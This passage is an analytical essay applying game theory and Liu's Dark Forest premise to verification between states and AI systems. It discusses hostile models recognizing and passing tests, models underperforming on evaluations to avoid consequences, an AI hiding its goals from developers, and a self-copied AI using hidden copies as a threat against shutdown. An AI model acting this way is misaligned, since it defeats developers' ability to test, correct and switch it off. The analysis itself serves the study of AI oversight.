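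Inspectors who account for nearly all of a country's chips could still miss a project of that size. If the country has five million chips and they find 98 per cent of them, 100,000 are still missing.

Computing power is also a poor guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a developer could match that run three years later with about 3,700 chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that faster growth in computing power did not explain the company's acceleration. A treaty that limited chips would therefore allow more capable systems every year unless governments kept lowering the limit.

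A rival would learn more by testing the models themselves, but developers have reason to refuse, because tests thorough enough to be convincing might also reveal how to build such a model. The results would also apply only to the model as it was on the day of the test. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals, so the rival would need to know that nobody had changed the weights since.

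The rival would also have to trust the model's successors, because AI systems help build the next generation. If each generation had a 95 per cent chance of passing on a restriction intact, the chance that it survived ten generations would be only 60 per cent. Patell and Guest discuss a system that would refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same restriction. But making a restriction that hard to remove also makes mistakes hard to correct, and being able to change an AI system's goals is an important protection against accidents. If the United States bound its systems more firmly to reassure its rivals, it might have less control over those systems.

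A model that refused to design weapons could still make discoveries in physics or biology that people then used to design them. Blocking every such discovery would mean giving up much of what makes the model valuable.

### Reading an AI system's intentions

Developers have far better access to their own AI systems than any government has to a rival's cabinet. They can see every number inside a model and run the same conversation again with one word changed. But they have no reliable way to work out from those numbers what the model is trying to do. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, can identify some of the concepts a model uses, but they can't yet list all of its aims or show that such a list is complete. Goldstein raises a similar problem about military strength, which benchmark scores don't reveal.

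Developers therefore rely heavily on how models behave. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, since the models in *SURVAIVAL* often didn't do what they said they would. Records of what a model did with its tools are more useful, provided it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is hostile, and they have a test that a harmless system always passes and a hostile one fails nine times in ten. If the system passes, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 1 per cent. Now suppose that a hostile system recognizes the test four times in five and behaves well enough to pass whenever it does. After a pass, the chance that the system is hostile is still more than 8 per cent.

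Repeating the test can help. If the system's chance of recognizing each test is independent of the others, a hostile system has only about a 14 per cent chance of passing ten in a row, and ten passes lower the probability that it is hostile to 1.5 per cent. But all ten tests may share a clue that reveals they are tests, such as obviously invented company names. A system that spots the clue once will spot it every time, so later passes add no evidence to the first. Being able to run thousands of copies of the system is therefore a great advantage to developers only if the tests differ in ways that affect whether the system recognizes them.

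The system is in a much worse position to judge the developers. It can't test copies of them, and they control most of what it sees. If they tell it that they will keep its weights or listen to its objections, it may have no way to tell a sincere promise from a line in a test. Liu's premise that nobody can verify intentions therefore fits the system's position better than people's. To be believed, developers would need evidence that they couldn't easily fake, perhaps a long public record of keeping promises to earlier models.

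### Programs that can read each other

AI agents might be able to escape Liu's premise altogether. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how in 2004, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code. One suitable program holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

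With the payoffs used earlier, two players who submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program attacks, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither gains by switching, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on outside enforcement, repeated play or goodwill. Unlike in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player can't exploit the other's restraint, because doing so would take a different program, and the other's program would respond to that by attacking.

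Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile. Two peaceful programs that differ by one blank space will attack each other, so agents from different companies would probably fight even if they all wanted peace. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, it holds back without looking at its opponent. The rest of the time, it simulates how the opponent would act towards it and does the same.

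Two such programs always hold back against each other. Each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but every level has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain by holding back, so the chain runs for about 20 levels on average. Every level above the last one then holds back too. This regress resembles the chain of suspicion, except that it leads both sides to hold back. An opponent that always attacks does worse than one that holds back, because it gets 4 one time in twenty and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.1 instead of 3.

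With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each of those simulates two more. If each simulation has only a 5 per cent chance of stopping, their number can grow without limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, found a way to make such programs finish with any number of players. They also extended program equilibrium to agents with private information, such as how strong they are.

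### Why an honest party might refuse inspection

When parties can prove their strength, all but the weakest may have a reason to do so. Suppose armies range in strength from 1 to 10 and any government can let inspectors in. The government with the strongest army has a reason to do so, which means one that refuses must have a strength of 9 or less. A government at 9 then has a reason to prove it, and the same reasoning applies down to 2. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail if inspection is expensive, or if a government might be refusing only because it has no means of proving anything.

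Verification can also fail because inspectors see too much. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from earlier work on war, country A offers country B a share of some territory, and they fight if B refuses. B may be weak or strong, and either way it has a vulnerable point in one of two places. A won't attack that point on a guess, because it would lose more by choosing the wrong place than it would gain by choosing the right one. But anyone who inspects B's army will learn where the vulnerable point is.

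Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. A weak B wins with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.7, so a weak B will accept a share of 0.2 and a strong one needs 0.6. If A thinks B is only 20 per cent likely to be strong, it does best to offer 0.2 and take the risk:

- Offering 0.2 gives A 0.8 if B is weak and a war worth 0.2 if B is strong, an average of 0.68.
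- Offering 0.6 gives A 0.4 for certain.

A strong B could prevent the war by letting inspectors in. But A would then offer B 0.6, exactly what the war is worth to B, and could also strike B's weak point. If that strike left B 0.15 worse off, B would end up with 0.45. B therefore does better to refuse the inspectors and fight, although both countries could have been better off at peace.

AI agents might avoid this with programs that disclose information conditionally. B's program could reveal its strength and its weak point only to a program that is bound to leave the weak point alone and offer B 0.65. A would keep 0.35, more than the 0.2 it expects from a war with a strong opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome, including every efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others joined in punishing it.

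Many other splits are also equilibria, including one that gives B 0.61 and one that gives it 0.75, so A and B can still clash over which program to use. Each may try to commit first or refuse to look at the other's program, as in a commitment race. The theorem removes private information as an obstacle to peace but leaves the dispute over who gets what.

### What AI agents still lack

DiGiovanni and Clifton noted in 2023 that existing systems had nothing like these abilities, and present-day agents are still far from Tennenholtz's programs. His players can read a short rule and understand everything it does. An agent built on a language model consists of ordinary code, instructions and billions of weights, and nobody can predict all its behaviour by reading them. Agents could avoid this problem by simulating each other, as Oesterheld's program does, but each would need a full copy of the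 other.

Companies that sell access to their models won't give the weights to a competitor's agent. Agents built on the same open-weight model can verify each other more easily, since each already has the weights and needs only the other's instructions. Each would still have to prove that the instructions it showed were the real ones, that no hidden program was overriding them, and that its owner wouldn't change them soon afterwards. A server that both owners trusted could run the two agents together and show each side only the result.

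Letting an opponent simulate your agent also makes it easier to exploit, because the opponent can run it ten thousand times to search for an argument that makes it give in during a negotiation. So an honest, peaceful agent may have the same reason to refuse inspection as the strong country in the example.

Even so, the obstacles to verifying AI agents are engineering, trade secrecy and the habits of owners, all of which people can change, whereas Liu's civilizations are limited by the speed of light. His assumption that verification is impossible is therefore weakest when applied to AI agents.

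### When hiding is the better choice

A party that can't prove it is harmless may prefer not to be noticed. Ou compares the danger of revealing oneself with the danger of hiding. Let revealing raise the probability of being detected by *λ*, and let detection raise the risk of extinction by *ρ*. If extinction is a loss of *M*, the benefits of contact are worth *B* and hiding costs *C*, then hiding is better when

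*λρM* > *B* + *C*

Suppose a tenth of civilizations are hostile and 70 per cent of strikes succeed. Even if all peaceful neighbours hold back, a civilization that others have detected faces a 7 per cent risk of extinction. Suppose also that an undetected civilization faces a 1 per cent risk, and that broadcasting raises the probability of detection from 10 to 50 per cent. Broadcasting then adds 0.4 × 0.06, or 2.4 percentage points, to the risk of extinction. A civilization should hide unless the benefits of contact and of avoiding the effort of hiding are together worth more than 2.4 per cent of the value it places on survival.

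With the same numbers, a civilization that expects its peaceful neighbours to hold back should not strike them. The case for hiding doesn't depend on a strike threshold, so it holds even when strikes are unreliable. If strikes succeeded only one time in five, broadcasting would still add 0.4 percentage points to the risk.

In the model, attacking carries a risk of being killed that hiding does not, so a civilization that puts survival above everything else will hide even if that risk is very small. Adding more civilizations strengthens the case for hiding, since each could be an attacker.

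In Ou's simulation with inherited behaviour, the share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70 per cent to 5 per cent or less in every run at these settings. Most kept broadcasting when there were no hostile civilizations and contact was valuable enough. In the other simulation, civilizations initially believed that strikes were very rare, so newcomers broadcast until they had seen others destroyed. When Ou prevented them from learning, they all kept broadcasting.

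The model leaves out what observers may conclude from silence. If peaceful parties usually send a costly signal, a party that others know about looks hostile when it doesn't send one. Hiding protects a civilization that nobody has noticed, but a government's rivals already know it exists. The government can hide only particular projects, and rivals may attack if they suspect one, as described earlier.

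### Intelligence that keeps quiet

An AI system can't hide from its developers in the way a civilization hides from its neighbours, because they built it and know where it runs, but it might be able to hide what it can do or what it wants. In *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*, an essay on Liu's trilogy, Bogna Konior suggests that human intellect may lie in the gap between thought and communication, in people's ability to decide what to disclose. Other animals deceive too, but people's choices are much more complicated. Liu's aliens have no such gap because they can see each other's thoughts, and Konior compares them to a computer screen.

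The humans in the novel exploit this difference. The aliens' subatomic computers can read any document and overhear any conversation on Earth, so the United Nations appoints four "Wallfacers", including Luo Ji, to carry out plans they never explain to anyone. The aliens can watch everything the Wallfacers buy and build, but they can't tell what it is for.

Under Konior's definition of intelligence, a test of an AI system as intelligent as a person would measure only what the system chose to show. Some models already do worse on tests when a high score would lead to consequences they have reason to avoid. A low score may also mean that the tester asked the wrong questions. Developers who want to set a safe limit on a system's abilities have to allow for both deliberate underperformance and poorly chosen questions.

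Ou's condition also suggests what might make a system more open. If a system expects developers to erase its goals as soon as they discover them, *ρ* is large and the system has a strong reason to hide its goals. Developers could lower *ρ* by responding less drastically to systems that admit to unwanted goals, and raise *B* by rewarding candour. This would work only if the system believed the developers, and they couldn't safely promise to leave a dangerous goal alone.

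### Threats that have to be seen

Deterrence and commitment fail if nobody knows about them. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks, but hasn't yet announced it, so it deters nobody. A party that wants others to back down has to show both that it can carry out its threat and that it will. It should reveal as little as possible if it wants them to overlook it instead.

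Some parties can reveal some facts about their forces and conceal others. A navy can let everyone count its submarines in port and keep their positions at sea secret. An AI system that had copied itself to other data centres would find this harder. Copies its developers didn't know about might survive, but they wouldn't deter anyone from switching off the original. To use the copies as a threat, the system would have to reveal that they existed, and the developers would start looking for them.
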